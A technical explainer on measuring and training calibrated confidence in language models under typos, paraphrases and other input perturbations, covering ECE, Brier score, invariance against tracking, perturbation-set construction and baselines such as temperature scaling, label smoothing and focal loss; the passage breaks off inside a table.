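# Training language models to keep calibrated confidence under input perturbation

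## Confidence, calibration and what input changes do to them

A language model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. A model is calibrated when that probability matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration matters wherever a person or a program acts on confident answers and sets doubtful ones aside. For example, a hospital might accept every automated triage decision made with more than 95% confidence and send the rest to a nurse. This works only if decisions made with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

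A model's confidence can match its accuracy on a dataset's original text but not on the same text with misspellings, different wording, different formatting or added irrelevant material. A perturbation is a change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same, and a clean input is one that has not been perturbed. Training for calibrated confidence under perturbation means changing the training examples or the loss so that confidence still matches accuracy on perturbed inputs.

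Developers publish little about calibration, even on clean inputs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although the older GPT-4 report had included some. Much of the direct evidence on perturbed inputs comes from far smaller models.

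### Reading confidence from a model

Many of those smaller models are text classifiers built on an encoder such as BERT, a network from Google that reads a whole passage at once. A final layer on top of the encoder produces one raw score, or logit, for each label, say "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

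The classifier picks the label with the highest probability, and that probability serves as its confidence.

A generative model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. It assigns each token a probability given everything before it, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the answer. Long answers get small products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For lettered options, the probability of a single token, such as "B", is enough. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the probability of a free-text answer applies to its wording, not to the claim it makes. If a model could equally well write "Washington" or "George Washington", each version gets only part of the probability,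 no matter how confident the model is that he is the answer.

One way around this is to ask the model about its answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and measured the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, the values clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated; adding examples improved them. Because models split text into tokens differently, the code for *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", with and without a leading space or capitals.

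The remaining option is verbal confidence, where the model writes "80%" as part of its reply. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that the losses used to train ordinary classifiers reward accurate probabilities, but nothing in the usual training of a language model ties the words "Confidence: 80%" to being right 80% of the time. Even so, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that verbal confidence had about half the calibration error of the answer probability for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions (0.068 against 0.140). The advantage was less consistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat, and the study had to estimate the answer probabilities from ten sampled replies because the interfaces did not expose the real ones.

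Whether verbal confidence or token probability looks better calibrated also depends on the prompt used to compute the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer and its verbal confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when computing its token probability. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 with a bare question to 0.732 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change switched which measure was better calibrated. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers were fixed, so a change of prompt can worsen calibration by changing confidence alone, without causing any new mistakes.

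Some products return a field called "confidence" that is none of these. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined models that choose in a single pass among options the caller supplies. In one example, the chosen option had a probability of 0.896, but the confidence field was 0.632. The field measured how concentrated the probabilities were across the options, which is reasonable to report but should not be compared with accuracy.

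### Calibration and the measures of it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration describes groups of answers, so it cannot show whether a particular answer given with 80% confidence is correct, as Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*.

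The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the first group are right, accuracy in that bin is 0.80, a gap of 0.10. If 26 of the second group are right, accuracy is 0.65, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The gap between average confidence (0.78) and overall accuracy (0.74) is only 0.04, because the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, so the two gaps partly cancel.

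ECE is popular because it is easy to read, but it has several known faults. Its value depends on the number of bins and on whether they have equal width or equal numbers of answers, and it comes out too high when there are few answers per bin. A model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer gets a perfect score, even though that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A more accurate model can also have a higher ECE. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model and an older convolutional network to classify news posts. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but had more than twice the ECE (9.5% against 4.0%).

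Three other measures fill some of the gaps. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative log of the probability given to the true outcome. For a classifier, that outcome is the correct label, and NLL is also the standard training loss. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

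The table below compares the measures on the same 100 answers. The second row sets the confidence in each bin to that bin's true accuracy, and the third sets every answer's confidence to the overall accuracy. NLL here treats confidence as the predicted probability that the answer is correct.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.588 | 0.59 |
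| 0.8 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.559 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.573 | 0.50 |

ECE cannot separate the last two rows, and AUROC cannot separate the first two because it depends only on the order of the confidences. The Brier score distinguishes all three, but by small amounts, and it gives the uninformative constant a slightly better score than the original model. A Brier score usually depends mostly on how often the model is wrong and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a change in accuracy can hide a change in calibration. NLL also mixes these factors, and it penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer at 0.99 adds about five times as much to the loss as one at 0.6, so a handful of bad labels can dominate the result.

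An estimator's ECE and AUROC can mislead even when both are good. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated confidence estimator that used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Knowing which questions are hard helps a lot when results are pooled over many questions, but it doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

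### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for poor calibration leaves the trained model alone. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With T above 1 the probabilities move closer together and confidence falls; with T below 1 it rises. Take two labels with logits 3 and 1. At T = 1 the higher one gets a probability of 0.88, and at T = 2 it gets 0.73. The chosen label stays the same for any T, since dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order, and accuracy therefore stays the same as well. (Chat models have a sampling temperature with the same arithmetic. There the software draws tokens at random from the rescaled probabilities, so it does affect what the model writes.)

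One finds T by searching for the value that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples the model did not train on, which takes seconds or less. Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one image classifier, but only from 8.0% to 4.1% on 20 Newsgroups, a text dataset. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model tuned on human preferences looked badly calibrated, and that setting T to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. Verbal confidence has no logits to divide, but Tian and colleagues got a similar effect by raising the stated probabilities to a fitted power and rescaling them.

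Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to fit T come from the same distribution as the inputs the model later receives, which is not true when those inputs are perturbed.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation family is a group of perturbations made the same way. The examples below all start from the question "Who wrote the novel Frankenstein?"

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos | "Who wrtoe the novel Frankenstien?" |
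| Synonym swaps | "Who authored the novel Frankenstein?" |
| Paraphrases | "Frankenstein is a novel by which writer?" |
| Prompt formats | The same question after "Provide an answer to the question" instead of "Answer the question" |
| Added passages | The same question after a paragraph about the geology of Lake Geneva |

An added passage can also be contradictory, such as a claim that Lord Byron wrote the book. Within a family, the change may be random, or an attacker may search for the typo or synonym that does the most harm. Random changes and those chosen by an attacker can have very different effects.

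Researchers need to check whether a change to the input preserves the correct answer. Swapping letters at random in an arithmetic problem, for example, can alter the numbers and may make the answer unrecoverable, in which case the model's confidence should fall.

Perturbation also differs from a change of domain, where the model is given new material, such as medical questions after training on trivia. Papers on "robust" calibration often test domain changes instead. Kong and colleagues, for example, tested classifiers on topics that matched none of the training labels, where the ideal response is to spread probability evenly over the labels. That response would usually be wrong for a misspelled film review, which still has a correct label.

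### Why perturbation usually brings overconfidence

Accuracy tends to fall when inputs are noisy, and confidence tends to fall by less. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On clean reviews, its accuracy was 89.0% and its average confidence was 97.1%, so it was already somewhat overconfident. They then ran an attack that replaces influential words with synonyms until the predicted label changes. Accuracy dropped to 20.4% but average confidence only to 86.0%, widening the gap from 8 points to about 66. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so it was at least about 0.66 on the attacked reviews. The attack was a worst case by design, and ordinary typos do less harm, but accuracy still typically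 falls more than confidence.

Overconfidence comes partly from the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its NLL by making those predictions more extreme. Guo and colleagues linked this to overconfidence in large networks but did not claim to have proved the cause. The softmax also contributes, because it depends only on the differences between the scores and has no separate signal for an unfamiliar input. If swapping in a synonym moves the scores far enough towards the wrong label, the model makes a confident mistake that looks the same as any other confident answer.

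However, a model that is underconfident on clean inputs can appear better calibrated under noise, only because its accuracy falls closer to its confidence. Perturbation can also worsen the ranking of answers by confidence. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reports that for LLaDA, a language model that fills in text in parallel, AUROC on maths problems fell from 0.666 to 0.633 under real human typos.

These failures matter most where software relies on a confidence threshold. Brom set thresholds on clean text so that the decisions above them would reach a target accuracy, and found that accuracy fell below the target when the text contained ordinary typing noise. Raising the temperature would lower confidence on clean inputs as well as noisy ones, and a deployed system receives both without labels to distinguish them. The model therefore has to be trained to respond differently to clean and noisy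 inputs.

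## Choosing the perturbations and the confidence wanted on each

Before training, a developer has to choose the perturbations and decide whether to require invariance or tracking for each. Invariance means that confidence stays the same when the input is perturbed, and tracking means that it falls as much as accuracy does.

### Invariance and tracking

Suppose a model answers 80% of clean questions correctly, with an average confidence of 82%, and typos cut its accuracy to 65%. If its average confidence stays at 82%, its confidence is invariant to the typos, but the model is 17 points overconfident. If its confidence instead tracked the drop in accuracy, the average would fall 15 points to 67%, leaving the same 2-point gap as on clean inputs.

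Write a and c for accuracy and average confidence on clean inputs, and a′ and c′ for the same quantities on perturbed inputs. Invariance gives c′ = c, so the new gap is

c′ − a′ = (c − a) + (a − a′)

If confidence stays steady under perturbation, every point of lost accuracy becomes a point of overconfidence. Tracking requires confidence to change by as much as accuracy does (c − c′ = a − a′). Training for steady confidence therefore gives calibrated confidence only if accuracy also holds steady (a′ = a).

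Matching average confidence to average accuracy is not enough either. Suppose the typos garble a key word in 30 of 100 questions and leave the other 70 readable. Accuracy drops to 30% on the garbled questions and stays at 80% on the readable ones, so overall accuracy is again 65%. A model that reports 65% on every question has an ECE of zero, but it is 15 points underconfident on the readable questions and 35 points overconfident on the garbled ones. The model should instead keep its confidence near 80% on the readable questions and lower it to about 30% on the garbled ones.

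Invariance is easier to test than tracking, because the test only compares two confidences for the same question and needs no answer key, while a test of tracking needs correct answers for many questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method of testing language software, makes a related distinction for predictions. Its invariance tests check that a prediction stays the same after a harmless edit, and its directional tests check that it changes in a stated direction. A directional test could check that confidence doesn't rise as typos accumulate, but not that it falls far enough.

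In practice, too, confidence can stay steady while accuracy falls. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed apostrophes and accents from French test questions or added typos. Among the answers that the open model Qwen3-14B gave with 40 to 50% confidence, average confidence was about 46% on both the original and the more heavily edited text, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. ECE over all answers barely changed (6.5% and 6.0%), so it did not reflect this drop.

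### Which requirement fits which family

The choice depends mainly on what the perturbation does to the information needed for the answer.

| Family | Effect on the information | Confidence wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and prompt formats | None lost | Unchanged |
| Synonym swaps | None lost if the synonym fits the context | Unchanged |
| Irrelevant passages | None lost, but more text to read | Unchanged |
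| Light typos | Almost none lost | Nearly unchanged |
| Heavy character noise | Some or most lost | Falls with accuracy |
| Contradictory passages | New evidence, which may be wrong | Depends on how reliable the passage is |

Keeping confidence unchanged is the right target for a model that also keeps its accuracy. If a model answers paraphrases less accurately than the original questions, keeping the same confidence makes it overconfident, even though the paraphrases lost no information. Training should then aim to keep both the answers and the confidence the same across paraphrases, and testing should still compare confidence with the model's actual accuracy.

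The right confidence target for typos depends on the kind of typo. In *Unsure but Certain*, LLaDA solved 76.5% of maths problems containing real human typos that left the numerals intact, but only 37% when characters were swapped at random. AUROC also fell further with the random swaps, to 0.575. Requiring confidence to stay nearly unchanged might suit the real typos, but it would be badly wrong for the random swaps.

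Passages that contradict the model's answer need a separate rule for how much its confidence should change. A claim that Lord Byron wrote *Frankenstein* should barely affect it, but a recent news report might justify changing an answer the model learned years earlier.

Yu and colleagues found that confidence on the clean input partly predicts which answers noise will overturn. Most of the correct answers that became wrong under their random edits had started with a small gap in probability between the top two options. Brom found no such pattern when attacking a fine-tuned classifier with typos. Decisions that changed after a few typos had much the same range of clean confidence as those that took more, and even a confidence of 0.9999 did not show that a decision would survive. The models and tasks differed, but one would expect this contrast between random noise and an attack that searches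 for weak points.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Changing a prompt can alter a model's answer as well as its confidence, and a new answer may warrant a different confidence. Xia and colleagues separated these effects in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by scoring three properties of a confidence method.

Robustness means that confidence stays the same when the prompt changes but the answer does not. The study kept each question fixed and varied the instruction in ten ways, such as "Answer the question" and "Provide an answer for the question". GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked out the prompts whose answers meant the same as the answer to the default prompt. The score is

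robustness = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidence across those prompts)

where SD is the standard deviation. If the answer keeps its meaning, it is equally right or wrong under every prompt, so invariance and tracking agree. The score leaves out prompts that changed the answer, which were 12% of the total on the TriviaQA dataset and 36% on PopQA.

Stability means that equivalent answers get the same confidence. The model produced ten randomly sampled answers to a fixed prompt, and GPT-4o grouped them by meaning. The same formula was then applied to the largest group. Stability is narrower than invariance and concerns changes in the wording of the answer rather than in the input. Robustness is closer to invariance.

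Sensitivity means that answers with different meanings get different confidences. Let D(A, B) be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group A and one from group B. Then

sensitivity = average over questions of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on 11 models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. The open models had 7 to 123 billion parameters, and they tested GPT-4o with the five methods its interface allowed. The table gives averages across models for PopQA, the dataset on which the models were least accurate.

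| Method | Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities, adjusted for length | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood with a fitted scale and shift | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
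| P(True) | The model's own true-or-false check | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Verbal confidence | The model's stated number | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Calib1 | Separate classifier reading question and answer | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Attention score | Statistic of the attention layers | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | Statistic of the internal activations | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
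| SAPLMA | Classifier on activations at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | Classifier on activations at the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No method was best on everything. Nearly all scored high on robustness and stability and low on sensitivity. Verbal confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but the worst ECE in the table, which is the clearest warning against training for invariance alone. P(IK) scored zero on sensitivity because it is estimated before there is an answer. Across models and methods, higher robustness went with somewhat lower AUROC (rank correlation −0.33). Larger models did slightly better on the three new scores, but not consistently.

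Robustness scores look better than they are because they can't fall below 0.5. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. SAPLMA's score of 0.87 on another dataset, Natural Questions, means that confidence typically varied by about 13 points for the same answer. In one case, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer to a chemistry question under all ten prompts, but stated a confidence of 1 under five and 0 under the other five. Verbal confidence was also less robust to changes in the confidence request than to changes in the answer prompt, with average scores of 0.913 and 0.986 respectively.

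Sensitivity has a different weakness, because its formula gives credit for a difference in confidence between answers even when the wrong answer gets the higher confidence. When asked which lens is thicker at its edges than in the middle, Llama-70B stated a confidence of 1 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0 in the right ones, "Concave lens" and "Concave". It received perfect scores for both stability and sensitivity. The three scores can be computed without an answer key, but they can only supplement a comparison with accuracy.

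The study covered short factual questions in English and left out methods that measure agreement among several sampled answers. It also did not test questions with typos or other damage, so its robustness scores apply only to changes to the instructions.

### Building a perturbation set

Yu and colleagues give a good example to follow for typos and similar edits. They built 4,200 sets, each with an original French input and two edited versions. To make a typo, their program replaced a letter inside a word with one next to it on a French keyboard. It did not change numbers, task markers or the words a question was about, and it rejected typos that spelled another common word. When removing apostrophes, it skipped cases such as "d'eux" ("of them"), which would become "deux" ("two").

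The two versions differed in severity. For typos and missing accents, the milder version changed about 5% of words and the more severe one about 10%. The more severe version kept every edit from the milder one and added at least one more, so any difference between them came from the added edits and not from editing different words.

The share of edited words is only a rough guide to damage, since one altered digit can ruin a maths problem while ten typos may do nothing to a long review. A developer should also measure accuracy at each level of perturbation. In Yu and colleagues' tests, high-severity typos lowered the six models' accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.0 points. A test of whether confidence tracks accuracy needs at least one level where accuracy clearly falls, because otherwise a model that never lowers its confidence will pass.

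The next step is to check that the edits have not changed the right answer. Two language models screened all 4,200 sets. Three people then reviewed the 26 sets that one of the models had failed or not judged properly, plus a random sample of 210. The researchers replaced four sets. Their reviewers also rejected unreadable text, which makes sense for a benchmark of everyday typing. For tracking, it is better to reject only edits that change the answer, and to keep a separate, heavier level of perturbation for inputs whose answer has become hard or impossible to recover.

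Paraphrases are harder to check because any word may change. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to reword maths problems while keeping all numbers, units, entities and constraints, and a program requested a new version whenever the numbers did not match. This check catches a missing number but not a change from "at least" to "at most". *The Wording Effect* (2026) also discards rewordings if a changed unit or logical condition would alter the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) keeps a paraphrase only if all its judges agree that it is equivalent to the original.

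Human reviewers need a precise question. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues warned that people may call two sentences "similar" just because few words differ. They instead had reviewers rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed requiring an average of at least 4. Examples from TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, averaged 3.28. For paraphrased questions, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) told annotators to accept a pair only if the paraphrase did not "add, remove, or change key entities, relations, conditions, or the answer-bearing intent".

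Strict checks on perturbed examples can remove most of them. Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity limits in the TextFooler attack until people agreed that its edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar check. The original attack produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 film reviews, and the stricter version produced 825. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of that drop may have come from rejecting valid substitutions, but much of the models' apparent weakness came from edits that changed the text's meaning.

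In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had five people label each attacked example and kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. Their abstract describes around 90% of attack examples as invalid or ambiguous, but the detailed breakdown shows a smaller share. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80% for changing too many words or failing to fool other models. Of the rest, 30 to 40% failed because people disagreed about the label and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. Automatic similarity scores can't replace human review. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), manual review found that only 11% of attack examples preserved the meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores suggested.

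All versions of one question should go into the same split of the data, so that a model is not tested on a misspelled copy of a question it trained on. This is also the time to decide which perturbation families to reserve for testing.

### Training on perturbations that change the answer

TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" in one film review, and an attack in *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". If the edited text enters the training set with its original label, the model learns to disregard the word that carries the opinion. A penalty on changes in confidence makes this worse by pushing the model to be as sure of the original label as it was before the edit.

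Faulty test labels can hide overconfidence. Suppose 20 of 100 paraphrases change the correct answer, but the dataset keeps the original labels. A model trained to ignore the changes gives the original answer 90 times, with 90% confidence on every paraphrase, so it appears perfectly calibrated. But it is right on about 72 of the 80 valid paraphrases and almost none of the other 20, so it is overconfident by about 18 points.

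The opposite mistake is to count a justified change as a failure. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), synonym swaps disrupted a language model's grading of student answers more than any other perturbation. Some of the swaps changed the answer's meaning, so it was reasonable to mark those answers wrong.

The clearest experiment on excessive invariance is in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). It tested a model that classifies handwritten digits and was proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test images under any change below a set size. The researchers then made changes within that limit that led human judges to see a different digit, so the model's prediction should have changed too. The model's predictions matched the human judgments on only 60% of the images altered by a program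 and 12% of those altered by hand.

There is less evidence for text. *CLINE* (2021) describes a film review that was edited to become negative. An ordinary BERT model classified the edited review correctly, but one trained with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, still classified it as positive. This is a single case study, and both it and the digit experiment looked at predicted labels, not confidence.

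A developer can test for the problem with the edits that failed the answer check, provided someone relabels them correctly. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, similarly has separate tests for models that react too much to paraphrases and models that react too little to changes that matter. Its baseline models lost more accuracy on the tests for reacting too little. The corresponding test for confidence is whether the probability of the old answer drops when an edit makes that answer wrong.

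## Simple baselines: temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss and entropy penalties

Four simple methods can reduce overconfidence without any perturbed training data. Temperature scaling adjusts the outputs of a trained model, while label smoothing, focal loss and entropy penalties each change a line or two of the training loss. A more complex method is worth using only if it outperforms these four, because some of its benefit on perturbed inputs may come from lowering confidence on all inputs.

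### What each method does to the gradient

For a single training example, the ordinary loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the logit of label k is

p_k − q_k

where the target q_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Because a softmax never quite reaches 1, training never stops raising the correct logit. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, followed this process in an image classifier. Late in training, its loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, but its loss on misclassified ones rose because the wrong predictions were becoming more confident.

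Label smoothing takes a share β of the target and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

q_y = 1 − β + β/K, and q_k = β/K for every other label

With β = 0.1 and four labels, the target is 0.925 for the correct label and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is lowest at p_y = 0.925, where the correct logit is about 3.6 above the others. If p_y reaches 0.99, the ordinary gradient on the correct logit is −0.01, so training still raises that logit, whereas the smoothed gradient is +0.065, so training lowers it. Some papers define a smoothing of 0.1 slightly differently and divide the 0.1 among the wrong labels only, which leaves exactly 0.9 on the correct one.

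Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gets the example right:

loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ × log p_y

With γ = 2 and p_y = 0.9, the factor is 0.1² = 0.01, so the loss drops from 0.105 to 0.001. The gradient drops by less, because the factor itself changes with p_y. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that focal loss multiplies the ordinary gradient by

(1 − p_y)^γ − γ × p_y × (1 − p_y)^(γ−1) × log p_y

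| Probability of the correct label | Loss multiplied by | Gradient multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Under focal loss, examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence have almost no effect on training, and examples whose correct label has a probability p_y below about 0.3 count for a little more than under cross-entropy. The loss on a single example is still lowest at p_y = 1, but the gradient becomes very small as p_y approaches 1.

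An entropy penalty subtracts a multiple of the output entropy from the loss:

loss = −log p_y − λ × H, where H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely. If the correct label out of four has a probability of 0.9 and the other three share the rest equally, the entropy H is 0.435. With λ = 0.1, the penalty cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.062 and weakens the gradient on the correct logit from −0.100 to −0.070. The gradient reaches zero when the correct logit is 1/(λ × p_y) above the others, where p_y is the probability of the correct label. For λ = 0.1 that is a gap of about 10, or a probability of 0.9999, so this penalty limits confidence much less than label smoothing of 0.1, which stops at 0.925 on four labels. Matching that limit requires a λ of about 0.3. Focal loss is closely related to the entropy penalty, since Mukhoti and colleagues proved that focal loss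 is an upper bound on cross-entropy minus γ times the entropy.

With temperature scaling, the only gradient is the one used to fit T:

d(loss)/dT = (z_y − Σ_k p_k z_k) / T²

Here z_y is the correct label's logit and the sum is the average logit, weighted by the scaled probabilities. Take the logits 3 and 1, which give a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1. A right answer contributes +0.24 and a wrong one −1.76, so the two balance when 88% of such answers are right. If fewer are right, the fit raises T. (Training with a high temperature inside the loss is a different method, since it changes the model's weights.)

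### Underconfidence on clean inputs

If 90% of the reviews with a certain wording are positive, an ideal two-label classifier with unlimited training data should give the positive label a probability of 0.90 for that wording. The table shows the probability it gives if it minimizes each loss exactly.

| Method | Confidence at the minimum |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.90 |
| Ordinary loss, then a fitted temperature | 0.90 |
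| Entropy penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.69 |

All three modified losses make a perfectly trained model underconfident. They can still help because real networks overfit and become overconfident, and the two errors partly cancel. How well they cancel depends on the dataset, the model and the length of training. Temperature scaling is safer in this respect because it leaves a calibrated model unchanged and can raise confidence as well as lower it.

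None of the four methods uses perturbed inputs, so they can improve calibration on such inputs without making confidence track changes in accuracy any better. Suppose a model's accuracy and average confidence are both 90% on clean inputs, and typos cut accuracy to 80% but confidence only to 88%. A loss that lowers confidence by 8 points everywhere makes average confidence match accuracy on the misspelled inputs, but it also makes the model 8 points underconfident on clean inputs. Confidence still falls by only 2 points when accuracy falls by 10.

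### Results for the modified losses

The best-known test of label smoothing on language models, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), shows this trade-off. Desai and Durrett trained BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining, on two tasks. In the first, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. They were trained on SNLI and tested on both SNLI and MNLI, which draws its text from other genres. In the second, the models chose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. They were trained on SWAG and tested on both SWAG and HellaSWAG, which was built to be harder for such models. The table gives ECE in percent, with temperatures fitted on the training domain.

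| Model and test set | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss + temperature | Label smoothing | Label smoothing + temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI (training domain) | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 8.37 |
| BERT, MNLI (new domain) | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 4.05 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI (training domain) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI (new domain) | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG (new domain) | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 5.34 |
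| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG (new domain) | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

For BERT, label smoothing nearly tripled ECE on SNLI and roughly halved it on MNLI. A model trained without smoothing and then given a fitted temperature did slightly better than the smoothed model on MNLI and far better on SNLI. For RoBERTa, label smoothing made calibration worse on both datasets. Label smoothing was clearly the better choice on HellaSWAG, where BERT's accuracy was only 34%, compared with 79% on SWAG. This would make sense if smoothing mostly lowers confidence, since lower confidence helps most where accuracy has collapsed. Oddly, fitting a temperature made the smoothed models' calibration worse on SNLI, although a temperature below 1 should correct underconfidence.

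Label smoothing has also been useful for larger models. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models to follow instructions and tested them on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models overconfident, and label smoothing reduced the calibration error with almost no change in accuracy. In a generative model, every token in the vocabulary is a label, so with 100,000 tokens and β = 0.1, the correct token's target is just over 0.9 and every other token's target is one millionth.

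The benefit of smoothing grew with model size. It was visible for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller at 3 billion and smaller still at 1 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its predictions enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

Mukhoti and colleagues reported that focal loss gave better calibration than the ordinary loss or label smoothing on a range of image and text datasets. They found that stopping the ordinary training early also improved ECE, but led to significantly more test errors. Focal loss also made it easier to detect corrupted images as unusual, but this does not show that confidence matched accuracy on them.

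These experiments used new domains or standard test sets, so they don't show how the three losses affect confidence on misspelled or paraphrased text. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, may be a stronger alternative, since Park and Caragea found that it gave lower ECE than either label smoothing or temperature scaling.

### Temperature scaling on perturbed inputs

Direct tests of temperature scaling on noisy text seem at first to disagree. In *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to recognize six emotions in Twitter messages. They then corrupted the test messages with random character edits and applied a temperature fitted on clean text.

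| Noise | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.13% | 0.020 | 0.019 |
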